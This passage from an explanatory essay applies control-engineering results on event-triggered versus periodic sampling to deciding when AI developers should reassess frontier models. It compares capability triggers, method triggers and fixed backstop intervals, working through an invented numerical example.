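The factor is therefore correct for this system. The 1999 paper also gives a figure of 4.7, but that compares event-based resets with an ordinary controller that applies a constant push between samples. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the timing of the samples. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* later extended the result to noisy measurements and proved that, for a single quantity of this kind, no other event-triggered controller with the same average sampling rate does better.

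The advantage of event-based sampling over a fixed schedule can shrink with more than one quantity to control. Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2017), in *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control*, showed that for *n* wandering quantities the advantage is a factor between 1 + 2/*n* and 3. It is smallest when all the quantities matter and vary equally. With ten quantities, the lower limit is 1.2, so the best event-based rule might improve on a fixed schedule by only a fifth. An AI developer also has to follow many abilities at once, which is a reason not to expect a threefold gain from a capability trigger.

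The comparison with a method trigger is weaker still, because Åström and Bernhardsson's trigger fires whenever the quantity itself has moved far enough, whatever the cause. A method trigger responds to only one possible cause, so it can fire when capability has barely changed and fail to fire when capability has changed a great deal for another reason. The proof that event-based sampling is better therefore supports capability triggers much more than method triggers.

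Control engineers sometimes act on a cause before it has had its effect, which they call feedforward. For example, a heating system might respond to a fall in the outdoor temperature before the rooms get cold. Engineers usually combine this with an indoor thermostat, because the outdoor sensor can't detect an open window. Similarly, a method trigger can prompt a reassessment before a new training method changes a model's capabilities, but it can't detect capability growth from other causes.

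Two other differences affect every schedule. The wandering quantity moves up and down, while a model's capability mostly rises. If the rise is perfectly steady, an event-based trigger fires at equal intervals and has no advantage over a fixed schedule. The controller also returns the error to zero, whereas an assessment doesn't change the model's capability. The developer regains the margin only by adding safeguards or establishing that there is still room below the next threshold.

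Periodic sampling has a practical advantage that the factor of three doesn't account for. *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018) explains that an event-based controller needs constant monitoring and may have to act at any time, while periodic sampling lets engineers schedule the work. With periodic assessments, an AI company could book biologists and security specialists months ahead. The paper also describes an intermediate option, self-triggered sampling, in which the controller uses its latest measurement to calculate when it must measure again. The calculation has to be cautious, so the controller samples more often than an event-based one would. A developer could similarly schedule the next assessment sooner when a model is close to a threshold.

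But continuous monitoring may not be necessary. Åström and Bernhardsson also considered a controller that measures at a fast fixed rate but acts only when the quantity has passed its limit. This works nearly as well as continuous monitoring if the checks are frequent compared with the average time between actions. It closely resembles a capability trigger that runs light tests on every checkpoint and full assessments only when a score is high enough.

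### Why a method trigger needs a backstop

A developer that relies only on a method trigger has to be sure its definition of a new method is good. If the definition is so narrow that the trigger never fires, the developer never reassesses its model. With a six-month backstop, the worst case in the invented example is the ordinary 27% chance of a crossing. The developer could therefore start with an imperfect definition and improve it over time without losing the protection of a fixed schedule.

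The backstop also covers the growth that a method trigger is designed to ignore, such as larger training runs and many small refinements. It has to be short enough for the margin to outlast this growth:

*backstop interval < safety margin ÷ steady growth rate*.

In the example, that means an interval of less than 0.8 years, or about 9.6 months. A six-month interval leaves 3 points for jumps that the trigger misses. A three-month interval leaves 5.5 points but raises the number of assessments from 2.4 to 4.4 a year.

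A backstop set in months becomes too long if progress speeds up. If steady growth in the example doubled to 20 points a year, the model would gain 10 points in six months and cross the margin in every full period, even without jumps. This is a realistic concern because METR's staff found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. The developer could shorten the backstop when growth accelerates, or require an assessment after a set time or a set increase in effective compute, whichever comes first, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did.

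A capability trigger could remove much of the need for a backstop if its measurement were reliable. In the table of schedules, it gives the best result when combined with a method trigger, with 0.08 crossings a year from 2.5 assessments. The two cover different failures, since the method trigger lets testers prepare before a jump and the capability trigger responds to growth from any source. But no existing measurement covers all the abilities that matter, so a developer using both would still need a backstop date for reassessing the model regardless of either trigger.
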